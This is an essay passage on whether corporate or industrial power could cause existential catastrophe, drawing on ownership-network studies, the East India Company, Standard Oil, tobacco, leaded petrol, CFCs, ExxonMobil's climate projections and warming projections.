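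Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, made the first worldwide map of corporate ownership. They picked out 43,060 transnational corporations from a 2007 database of about 30 million companies and shareholders. They then traced everyone who owned part of these corporations and everything the corporations owned, directly or through other firms. This network had 600,508 members and just over a million ownership links.

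Next they estimated who could get their way in each company. Suppose a bank owns 51% of a steelmaker with sales of $100 million, and the steelmaker owns 51% of a car maker with sales of $300 million. As an owner, the bank has a claim on 51% of the steelmaker and about 26% of the car maker, or $129 million of sales. But a majority shareholder wins every vote, so the bank can decide what both companies do, and it controls $400 million. In general,

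A shareholder's control is the total of what it controls through each company it holds. For each company, that amount is the shareholder's degree of control multiplied by the sum of the company's sales and the company's own control of other companies.

This formula overcounts when companies own each other in circles, so Vitali and colleagues developed a method to correct it. They also tried two other rules for turning shares into control, both of which leave minority shareholders some influence, and got similar results.

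Vitali and colleagues found that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the transnational corporations' total sales. A small core of companies owned large parts of each other, and three quarters of them were financial firms. A group of 147 companies in this core held nearly 40% of the total control and had almost full control over itself. The researchers called the core's leading members an economic "super-entity".

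The 40% is a share of transnational corporations' sales, not of the world economy, which also includes governments, farms and millions of local firms. More importantly, companies that own shares in each other don't necessarily act together. Vitali and colleagues say no study has shown whether the core has ever acted as a bloc, but they think it is "not an unlikely scenario", since smaller webs of shared ownership have weakened competition in airlines, cars and steel. They acknowledge an argument that financial institutions generally don't buy shares to control companies, but cite evidence that some do.

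The core was also fragile. Lehman Brothers, one of the fifty most powerful shareholders in the 2007 data, went bankrupt in September 2008, and governments had to rescue several others. The dense financial ties that seem to give the core its power can also bring it down by spreading distress from one bank to the next. *The Community Structure of the Global Corporate Network* (2013) found that the network is also divided into clusters, which form mainly around the countries and regions where companies are based and much less around their industries.

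Ownership has since become more concentrated in index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list. Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo (2017), in *Hidden power of the Big Three?*, found that three American fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, were together the largest shareholder in 88% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated that shared ownership of competing airlines had raised American air fares by 3% to 7%, but Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the data and found no such effect.

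Even if the higher estimate is right, raising ticket prices by 7% takes far less power than controlling the economy. The fund managers invest other people's savings, and their clients can move the money elsewhere. The managers usually vote with a company's existing management. If they tried to use their votes to take power, the companies would still be subject to the laws of the countries where they operate.

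### A company with an army

The English East India Company gained more control than any modern corporation has. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia in 1600, and for its first century and a half it was mainly a trading business with fortified ports. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal, one of the richest regions in the world, at the Battle of Plassey. Eight years later the Mughal emperor, who had lost a war against the company, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces. It could then use those taxes to buy Indian goods and pay Indian soldiers. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian, and it came to rule well over a hundred million people.

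The Bengal famine of 1770 showed how government by shareholders could make a disaster worse. The company didn't cause the drought, but it kept collecting taxes from starving villages, and some of its employees profited by trading in rice. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal in 1772, reported that at least a third of the population had died, but that revenue had risen above its pre-famine level because officials had "violently kept up" the collection. The traditional death toll of about ten million comes from his estimate. Nobody had taken a census, and some historians consider the number far too high. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) gives 1.2 million.

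The company's finances collapsed soon afterwards. It had promised high dividends while paying for wars, its officials were enriching themselves at its expense, and a banking crisis in 1772 cut off its credit. The company asked the British government for a loan of more than a million pounds. Parliament lent the money and in return passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which began to put the company's rule under state supervision. In 1784 Parliament created a board of ministers to direct the company's political affairs. It opened most Indian trade to competitors in 1813 and ended the company's commercial business in 1833. In 1857 many of the company's own soldiers rebelled, and a year later the Crown took over the government of India. The company dissolved in 1874.

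The company met several of the conditions for domination. It had a legal monopoly at home, it beat its French rivals in India, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. But the state had granted the monopoly, and the Royal Navy and British regiments helped to win the company's wars. The state could also set the terms when the company needed money.

This correction came too late for the people who had starved, and it was designed mainly to benefit Britain. Parliament ended the company's independent power but took over its conquests instead of undoing them. Indians remained under foreign rule until 1947, and terrible famines continued under the Crown.

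### A king's private colony

In 1885, the European powers and the United States recognised the Congo Free State as the personal possession of Leopold II of Belgium. Like the East India Company, he had a private army and used it to make money. His officials set quotas for wild rubber, took villagers hostage until their relatives delivered it, and had people killed or mutilated. Estimates of the deaths from violence, hunger and disease vary from about one million to more than ten million, because there was no proper census until the 1920s.

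E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that the ships arriving in Antwerp were full of rubber and ivory, while those going back to the Congo carried mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the Congolese for their work. His campaign, a damning report by the British consul Roger Casement and pressure from foreign governments led Belgium to take the colony from its king, Leopold, in 1908. Within a few years, rubber plantations in Asia had destroyed the market for wild rubber. Leopold kept the colony for 23 years even though he never controlled a product that the world couldn't get elsewhere and depended on other states to recognise his claim.

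### Oil companies and oil states

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil tried to dominate an industry by commercial means. By about 1880 it refined roughly 90% of American oil, which people then used mainly as lamp fuel. It had obtained secret discounts from the railways, cut its prices to hurt competitors and bought them out when they weakened. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break it into 34 companies.

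By then rivals had reduced Standard Oil's share of refining to about two thirds. New oil fields in Texas had given other companies a supply that Rockefeller didn't control, and Russian and Dutch producers competed with him abroad. Electric light was also replacing the oil lamp, though cars soon created a much larger market for oil. The court's order did little harm to the shareholders, who became richer as the separate companies grew. Two of the largest merged again in 1999 to form ExxonMobil. Standard Oil could set prices and influence politicians, but it had no way to resist a court whose orders the government would enforce.

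In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab governments cut oil production and banned exports to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries. The price of a barrel roughly quadrupled in a few months, from about $3 to nearly $12. Aramco, which American oil companies then largely owned, carried out the Saudi government's embargo against the United States. The companies had the wells, pipelines and tankers, but Saudi Arabia could have seized everything if they had refused.

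The Arab governments lifted their oil embargo on the United States in March 1974 without getting the Israeli withdrawal they had demanded. Prices stayed high, and importing countries spent the next decade reducing their dependence. They built up emergency stocks, drilled in Alaska and the North Sea, and made cars more efficient. France switched most of its electricity generation to nuclear power. Members of the oil cartel OPEC also exceeded their quotas. Saudi Arabia held back its own output to support the price until it gave up in 1985, and the price collapsed the following year.

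The governments of oil-producing countries kept the power they had taken from the companies. The Saudi state directly owns 81.48% of Saudi Aramco and all the country's oil still in the ground, and under Saudi law only the government can set the company's maximum production. Aramco meets around 12% of world demand for crude oil, according to the business news site Zawya, but it cannot protect itself from wars between states. When fighting in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, its chief executive could only warn of "catastrophic consequences" and call for the route to reopen, as This is Beirut's *Oil Giant Saudi Aramco Says Annual Profits Down 12pct* (2026) reported.

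The disruption also shows roughly how much damage the loss of a vital input does. In April the IMF expected the economies of Qatar and Iraq, which export through the strait, to shrink by 8.6% and 6.8% in 2026. In July, according to figures published by the Australian Industry Group (2026), it forecast that oil prices would rise by 31.8% over the year but that the world economy would still grow by 3.0%, compared with 3.5% in 2025. Millions of people can lose their jobs or go hungry in such a crisis, which the global average doesn't show. But an industry would need to inflict a much larger loss than this to make every government obey.

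### Would economic domination be an existential catastrophe?

States stopped or took over the East India Company, the Congo Free State and Standard Oil because each depended on a government that could change the rules. Debt made the East India Company easier to control, and new suppliers weakened Standard Oil before the court did. The oil embargo was different because states imposed it. No higher authority could order them to stop, and they lost their leverage mainly because customers found other sources of oil and the producers competed with each other.

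These cases can't prove that every future attempt would fail, because there are few of them and an industry that already controlled the world's governments would no longer have to fear courts or armies. It would still face substitutes, quarrels among its own members and workers who refused to cooperate. But with that much power over armies, taxes and courts, it would in practice be a government. Evidence about how long it could last would have to come from the history of governments, and most of the dangers would be those of tyranny and war between states.

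Even if one company or industry came to dominate the world economy, that wouldn't by itself be an existential catastrophe. It would have no reason to want human extinction, since it would need workers and customers. Great cruelty wouldn't be enough either. The Bengal famine of 1770 killed at least a million people under the rule of the East India Company, which they couldn't vote out, but more than 250 million people live in Bengal today. A cruel economic empire would be an unrecoverable dystopia only if it could make its rule permanent.

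Economic domination could still be what Ord calls a risk factor. If the whole world relied on one supplier of food or energy, a single failure could cause famine everywhere at once. People who depended on the industry for their living would also find it hard to report its mistakes or force it to correct them. Even an industry that produces a fraction of one percent of world output can do that kind of damage by delaying a regulation or hiding evidence of harm.

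## How industries have delayed the correction of mass harm

An industry can keep selling a dangerous product without ruling anyone, as long as it delays the scientists, courts and governments that would stop it.

### Five stages of correction

When a product harms people, scientists usually detect the harm, the public hears of it, victims sue, governments regulate the product and customers switch to a substitute. The order varies, and companies have obstructed each of these steps.

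| Stage | How an industry can block it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Keep its own research secret, and pay for most of the outside research |
| Publicity | Manufacture doubt about the evidence |
| Liability | Withhold documents and hire expert witnesses |
| Regulation | Lobby, offer voluntary codes, capture the regulator |
| Substitution | Deny that a substitute exists, or stop looking for one |

*The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as deliberately misrepresenting knowable facts to promote an agenda. Its examples include drug companies' claims about opioid addiction and the National Football League's claims about brain damage. The tactic is cheap because a company only has to keep the safety of its product in question, not prove the product safe. If an industry earns $10 billion a year from a product, a $100 million campaign against a ban pays for itself by delaying the ban four days.

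Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. This can happen without bribery, because officials often need knowledge that only the industry has. When the US National Cancer Institute set out to develop a less hazardous cigarette, it invited tobacco companies to help plan the work. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the institute knew that the companies had expertise it lacked and assumed that they wanted safer cigarettes. The institute had no power to regulate cigarettes, so this wasn't strictly capture, but a regulator that depends on an industry for expertise is open to the same influence.

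The WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Commercial determinants of noncommunicable diseases in the WHO European Region* (2024) describes further methods, such as lobbying through patients' associations and using trade agreements to challenge laws on cigarette packets. Such challenges don't always succeed. Philip Morris brought one against Australia in 2011 and lost in 2015.

### Tobacco

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and larger studies in the United States and Britain confirmed the link in 1950. In December 1953 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies met John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill convinced them to fund science rather than shun it, and to use it to sow doubt. The following month they announced a Tobacco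 Industry Research Committee in more than 400 newspapers and assured readers that they did not believe cigarettes were harmful.

People inside the tobacco companies knew that nicotine was addictive. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote that "we are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

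Tobacco companies also offered governments voluntary codes in place of laws. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) describes a 1989 planning document, written for a major British tobacco company, which shows that the industry knew these codes didn't work. The industry promoted them to avoid binding rules and keep its access to ministers. Its programmes to discourage young people from smoking had the same purpose, and they either made no difference or led more young people to smoke.

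Correction was slow. The US Surgeon General reported on the dangers of smoking in 1964, warnings appeared on American packets in 1966, and cigarette advertisements disappeared from television and radio in 1971. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to about 11% today. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes that the settlement also dissolved three industry bodies, including the successor to the 1954 committee.

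The federal government sued the tobacco companies under a racketeering law that Congress wrote to fight organised crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for half a century and had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public". She forbade them to revive the industry's dissolved bodies in another form. She could not order them to give up the $280 billion in past profits that the government had sought, because an appeals court had already ruled that the law did not allow it. She also ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, but their appeals delayed the first ones until November 2017.

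The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year. The industry's deception can't account for all of these deaths. Many smokers today know the risk but can't stop or don't want to. Governments also collect a lot of money from cigarettes, and the world's largest cigarette maker is a Chinese state monopoly.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers who handled it at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died. In April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told engineers in New York that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. The US Surgeon General held a conference on the danger the following month.

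The manufacturer, Ethyl, suspended sales while a government committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. After a few months the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that harm might appear later and urged Congress to pay for more research. Congress didn't do so, and for about four decades most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory depended on money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont.

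Kehoe didn't need to fake anything, because one group did nearly all the research and nobody had good data to contradict him. He found lead in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic and concluded that some lead in the body was natural, although their glazed pottery also contained lead. He considered workers safe if their blood contained less than 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre. American health authorities now use 3.5 micrograms per decilitre as the reference value for children, according to *Estimating the burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure*.

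Clair Patterson, a geochemist, was trying to measure the age of the Earth when he found that lead contaminated his samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The American oil industry's trade association stopped funding his work.

Car makers then turned against leaded petrol, mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters rather than because it poisons people. Most new American cars had these devices, which clean exhaust fumes, from 1975. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than three quarters by about 1990, and *Economic Costs of Childhood Lead Exposure in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Attina and Trasande, 2013) reports that children's levels have fallen worldwide. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Sales continued elsewhere, sometimes with the help of bribes. Innospec,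 which made the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia. In July 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, 96 years after Henderson's warning.

Estimates of the damage from lead have grown while leaded petrol has disappeared. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure*, estimated that lead caused 530,000 deaths in 1990 and 900,000 in 2019, an increase that partly reflects a larger and older population. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023), two World Bank economists, estimated 5.5 million deaths in 2019 from heart disease and strokes alone. Their figure is higher because they counted effects of lead on the heart beyond raised blood pressure. They also estimated that children under five lost 765 million IQ points that year.

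These figures cover lead from every source, including batteries, paint and cooking pots, and nobody knows what share of the harm came from petrol. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) come closer to an answer for the United States, where petrol was the main source of lead for decades. They estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points per person.

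### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also helped to introduce chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants around 1930. They neither burn nor poison people, which made them much safer in a kitchen than the chemicals they replaced. But they are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom then destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and emerges unchanged:

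Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One atom can repeat this thousands of times.

*(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* recounts that in 1973 the chemist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported that nearly all the CFCs ever made were still in the air and posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that if production continued at the 1977 level, it would eventually remove 5% to 7% of the world's ozone, and public interest faded.

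DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, and maintained that there was none. In 1980 producers and users formed a lobby against further rules. Soon afterwards, when new rules looked unlikely, DuPont cut back its search for substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported that more than half of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared each spring. Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, explains why nobody had predicted it. Five conditions had to coincide, including temperatures below about −80 °C, ice particles on which chlorine compounds react, and the return of sunlight after the polar night. The rate of ozone destruction also rises with the square of the amount of active chlorine. The stratosphere contained about six times its natural amount of chlorine, so ozone broke down about 36 times as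 fast.

The industry lobby accepted international limits in 1986. By then DuPont had said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. CFCs brought in only around 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell the replacements at a higher price. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont rejected a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later it announced a complete phase-out, after an international panel confirmed that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well. Later amendments turned the treaty into a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996.

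Having a substitute to sell made DuPont's interests compatible with everyone else's. Tobacco companies had nothing comparable to sell until recently, which helps explain why they fought so much longer.

### The world avoided

Two groups of scientists have simulated what would have happened without the treaty. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) assumed that production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. In their simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar ozone holes lasted all year. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics fell almost to zero within about five years, because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that now occur over Antarctica. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled during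 summer in the northern middle latitudes.

*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) used the same growth rate and added the effect on plants. Ultraviolet radiation stunts plants, so they take less carbon dioxide out of the air. The paper estimated that, without the treaty, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. That would leave an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and add 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. CEEDS's *The beneficial climate impact of the Montreal Protocol through protecting plants* puts their direct contribution at 1.7 °C and the total at 2.5 °C, on top of the warming from other causes.

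Young said in a statement from the University of Exeter (2021) that a world without the treaty "would have been catastrophic for human health" and for vegetation. He told Eos that by about 2100, plants in the simulation took up only 15% as much carbon as they would with the treaty. Harvests would surely have suffered, but the model tracks carbon, not food, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would have starved. The results for plants are also uncertain because they depend on how strongly ultraviolet light slows growth, for which Young and colleagues had to try a range of values.

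The avoided world could well have been a global catastrophe, but neither simulation supports calling it an existential one. People can cover their skin, grow crops under glass and breed hardier plants. More importantly, they can stop making CFCs. Both simulations assume that production keeps growing for generations and that no one responds as people sunburn in minutes and crops wither. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the layer recovers once the chlorine is gone, though this takes decades. From 2017 to 2020, ozone outside the polar regions was still about 2% lower than before the damage became widespread, according to *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (2025).

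The Montreal Protocol still needs enforcement. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) warned in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that unexpected new emissions, including those of several CFCs, were undermining the treaty. Scientists traced much of the extra CFC-11 to eastern China, and those emissions then fell.

Luck also played a part in the outcome. Industry could have built similar compounds with bromine instead of chlorine, and bromine destroys ozone 45 times as effectively, according to Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010). Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that bromine would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole worldwide, in every season, during the 1970s. Chemists would probably not yet have known enough to identify the cause. In the summary of a later lecture, *The stratospheric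 ozone hole* (1997), Crutzen wrote that mankind had been "very lucky".

### What ExxonMobil's scientists projected

Exxon's scientists warned their managers about potentially catastrophic warming from 1977 onwards. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers to check the accuracy of the company's forecasts. They found 16 temperature projections in seven internal memos and five published papers from 1977 to 2003. ExxonMobil's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these projections, often with outside researchers, and had taken the other four from other people's work.

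Ten of the 16 projections (63%) matched the observed warming to within the margin of error. Some graphs contained several projections for different levels of carbon dioxide. If each graph or table counts only once, ten of 12 (83%) matched. The projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, about the same as those of independent scientists.

A vague forecast can pass this test more easily than a precise one, because it has a wider margin of error. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast with the assumption that nothing will change. Roughly,

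*skill* = 1 − (*error of the forecast* ÷ *error of assuming no change*).

If the temperature rises by 0.20 °C per decade, a forecast of 0.25 °C is off by 0.05 °C and an assumption of no change is off by 0.20 °C. The forecast's error is a quarter as large, so its skill is 75%. The projections that ExxonMobil's scientists modelled themselves had an average skill of 72%. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

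Exxon's scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, but the company's leaders spoke differently in public. In a 2000 report, under chief executive Lee Raymond, the company said that science could not confirm "any significant global warming" from fossil fuels. His successor, Rex Tillerson, still emphasised uncertainty about the main causes of climate change in 2013.

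Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have advised on some of the lawsuits against oil companies, but other researchers can check the projections against the temperature record. A more serious limit is that the forecasts are weak evidence of what delayed climate policy. DuPont's secrecy about C8 kept the neighbours ignorant. But ExxonMobil published some of its climate research, and government and university scientists were reaching the same conclusions, so secrecy can't have delayed climate policy by much. Public doubt and lobbying probably did, though it is hard to say by how many years. Governments also had reason to wait, because voters like cheap fuel.

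### How many deaths are due to companies?

In 2023 the medical journal The Lancet published a series on how companies affect health. It attributed about a third of all deaths to four kinds of product, namely tobacco, unhealthy food, fossil fuels and alcohol. Alcohol Action Ireland's *Powerful industries are driving ill health and premature mortality* gives the total as 19 million a year, or 34% of deaths worldwide. The WHO Regional Office for Europe followed in 2024 with figures for its 53 countries, which include Russia and Central Asia. The Guardian's *More than 2.5m estimated deaths a year in Europe* (2024) lists them by cause:

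| Cause | Deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1,151,575 |
| Fossil fuels | 578,908 |
| Alcohol | 426,857 |
| Diets high in salt, processed meat, sugary drinks or trans fats | 391,139 |
| Occupational risks | 174,732 |
| Sum | 2,723,211 |

Several news outlets wrote that four industries kill 2.7 million people a year in the region. Prescrire's *The WHO urges governments to stand up to health-harming corporations* shows that this number includes deaths from injuries and dangerous substances at work, which can happen in any industry. Without them the total is 2.55 million. That may still be too high, because it is the sum of the deaths linked to each cause, and a man who smoked, ate too much salt and died of a heart attack can count under both tobacco and diet.

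More importantly, such estimates compare the real world with one in which people had little or no exposure to the product, not with one in which companies were honest and governments regulated them well. Some people would still smoke and drink in a world with honest, well-regulated companies, and many would salt their own food. The estimates also leave out the products' benefits. Burning coal and gas pollutes the air, but it also heats homes and powers hospitals. Companies must therefore cause fewer than 19 million deaths a year by deceiving the public and obstructing regulation, but nobody has a good estimate of the number.

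Even the full 19 million deaths a year wouldn't threaten human survival. At that rate, deaths equal the toll of the Second World War about every four years, yet the world's population still grows by around 70 million a year.

### When a late correction is too late

In the three historical cases, governments or courts eventually acted against the industry, although cigarettes are still on sale.

| Product | Early warning | Correction | Years |
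|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Cancer studies, 1950 | US settlement, 1998 | 48 |
| Leaded petrol | Henderson's prediction, 1925 | End of sales for cars, 2021 | 96 |
| CFCs | Molina and Rowland, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |

The delays killed millions of people, but they left behind societies that could still act. For a late correction to work, people have to find the harm and stop it before it becomes irreversible:

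*time to detect* + *time to correct* < *time until the damage is irreversible*.

With CFCs, detection took longer than the dates above suggest. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (2026) calculates that instruments as good as today's satellites could have detected human damage to the ozone layer by the late 1950s, mostly from an industrial solvent. So about thirty years passed between that damage and the treaty. That was fast enough for chlorine, but a more destructive chemical would leave less time. If use grows by 10% a year, a chemical 45 times as destructive does the same damage about forty years earlier.

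*Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* (2026) discusses persistent chemicals such as CFCs and PFAS, which include DuPont's C8, as planetary threats. It uses three criteria that Persson and colleagues proposed in 2013: the chemical disrupts a vital process on Earth, nobody discovers the effect until it is global or bound to become so, and the effect is hard to reverse. Carbon dioxide meets the third, because most of the warming it causes lasts for centuries after emissions stop. The harm from a pathogen that escaped from a company's laboratory would be even harder to correct, because the pathogen would keep spreading after the company closed.

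A product can also harm the people who have to correct the damage it does. Americans lost an average of 2.6 IQ points to lead and still took it out of petrol, but they might not have managed it if they had lost 26 points each. An industry could have a similar effect by weakening universities, newspapers and courts, though it would have to do this in every country at once.

The historical record is also a biased sample. If a hundred planets like Earth each invented one dangerous chemical, and it killed everyone on twenty of them, historians on the other eighty would all report that their society had corrected the problem in time. They would report the same if everyone had survived on all hundred planets. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this effect the "anthropic shadow". Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that correction always comes in time.

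Another bias makes correction look slower than it is, because harms that regulators catch early seldom become famous. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, but in very few in the United States.

The anthropic shadow mainly hides disasters that leave nobody to record them. A product that killed half of humanity would have left billions of survivors, and no industrial product has killed nearly that many people. If the harm from products varied smoothly from mild to fatal for everyone, disasters of that size should occur before an extinction. Their absence is some reassurance about poisons and pollutants, which tend to harm some people much more than others. It is less reassuring about a hazard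 that would kill either almost nobody or almost everybody.

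## Whether human-made physical damage could end civilisation

No industrial poison or pollutant has come close to killing everyone, but people can now cause damage on a larger scale. Burning fossil fuels heats the whole planet, smoke from a nuclear war could ruin harvests on every continent, and biologists may learn to make germs that would never evolve naturally. At least one company hopes to sell a way of dimming sunlight. Each danger depends on different people, and companies control much less of the worst damage than governments do.

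### How much warming comes from fossil fuel companies?

Russell used the fossil fuel industry to illustrate a badly chosen objective, and scientists can now estimate how much warming its products have caused. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, examined 180 producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. They estimated each producer's contribution by running a climate model with all the world's emissions, running it again without that producer's carbon dioxide and methane, and comparing the temperatures. By 2023 the world was about 1.30 °C warmer than in 1850–1900. The 180 producers account for 0.67 °C of this, including 0.33 °C from the 14 largest. Most of the rest comes from smaller producers, farming, forest clearance and other gases.

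Quilcaille and colleagues also analysed 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023. Climate change had made all of them hotter and more likely. It had made 55 of them at least 10,000 times more likely, so these would have been virtually impossible without it. About half of the added heat came from the producers' emissions.

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated what such heat costs. They calculated how much each producer had warmed the planet and how much hotter this had made the five hottest days of the year in each region. They then used past economic data to estimate the income that people there had lost. For 1991–2020, the losses from 111 producers came to $28 trillion, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. The central estimate is about $930 billion a year on average, or roughly 1% of world output in 2020. Losses were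 greatest in tropical regions, which have contributed least to the warming.

A single company's share of the warming is small. Chevron, the largest emitter among companies with private shareholders, had warmed the world by about 0.025 °C by 2020. Without Chevron, the world might be less than 0.025 °C cooler, because the calculation removes Chevron's oil without adding any that rivals might have sold in its place. Callahan and Mankin also don't count the benefits of the energy, which they say produced "immense prosperity". But they leave out damage from floods, storms and rising seas, so the full damage is larger than their estimate.

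Many of the producers are also states or state-owned companies. Callahan and Mankin trace half of the losses to state-owned companies, and the former Soviet Union is the largest single emitter in the historical records. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* attributes about 54% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide in 2024 to state-owned companies and 24% to investor-owned ones. The top ten emitters were all state-owned. ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips together accounted for 5.5%, so closing all five would leave more than 94% of the emissions even if nobody replaced their output. Nearly 90% of the emissions in the database come from customers burning the fuel rather than from wells and mines.

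Governments also decide how quickly to give up fossil fuels. At the UN climate conference in November 2025, more than 80 countries proposed a plan to do so. According to InfluenceMap, countries such as Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India blocked it. Oil companies have no vote at these conferences, although they delayed action by casting doubt on warming that their own scientists had predicted.

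### How hot could the world get?

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. The projection falls only to 2.6 °C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and to 1.9 °C if they keep every promise they have announced. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expects 2.8 °C under current policies, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

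UNEP also considers it too late to stay below 1.5 °C, the more ambitious goal of the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even in the best case, warming would reach 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century before falling. Climate Action Tracker's warning of an "irrecoverable overshoot" means that temperatures would not return to below 1.5 °C, not that civilisation could never recover.

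The real outcome could be worse than these central estimates, partly because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Scientists describe the response by the warming that eventually follows each doubling of the gas:

*eventual warming* = *sensitivity* × log₂(*concentration* ÷ *concentration before industry*).

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, estimates that doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million to 560 would eventually cause about 3 °C of warming. But *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an 18% chance that the same doubling would eventually cause more than 4.5 °C.

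Warming could also set off natural changes that cause more warming. Thawing Arctic soil releases methane and carbon dioxide, as do fires and droughts in the Amazon. In one simulation that Kemp and colleagues mention, low clouds over the oceans suddenly broke up and the world warmed by about another 8 °C. The breakup required around 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, nearly three times today's level. Present policies would not produce that concentration this century.

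### Could a hotter climate end civilisation?

*Climate Endgame* calls for research into the worst cases of climate change, which are poorly understood. It doesn't predict that climate change will cause human extinction, but it gives four reasons to worry. Changes in climate contributed to the fall of earlier societies and to all five great mass extinctions. Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. Many smaller failures in food, finance and government could happen together and make each other worse. Finally, a damaged climate could prevent people from recovering from a different catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

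About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Kemp and colleagues calculate that about 2 billion people could live in such heat by 2070. They also cite a study of the four biggest maize regions, in which the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% with 2 °C of warming to 86% with 4 °C.

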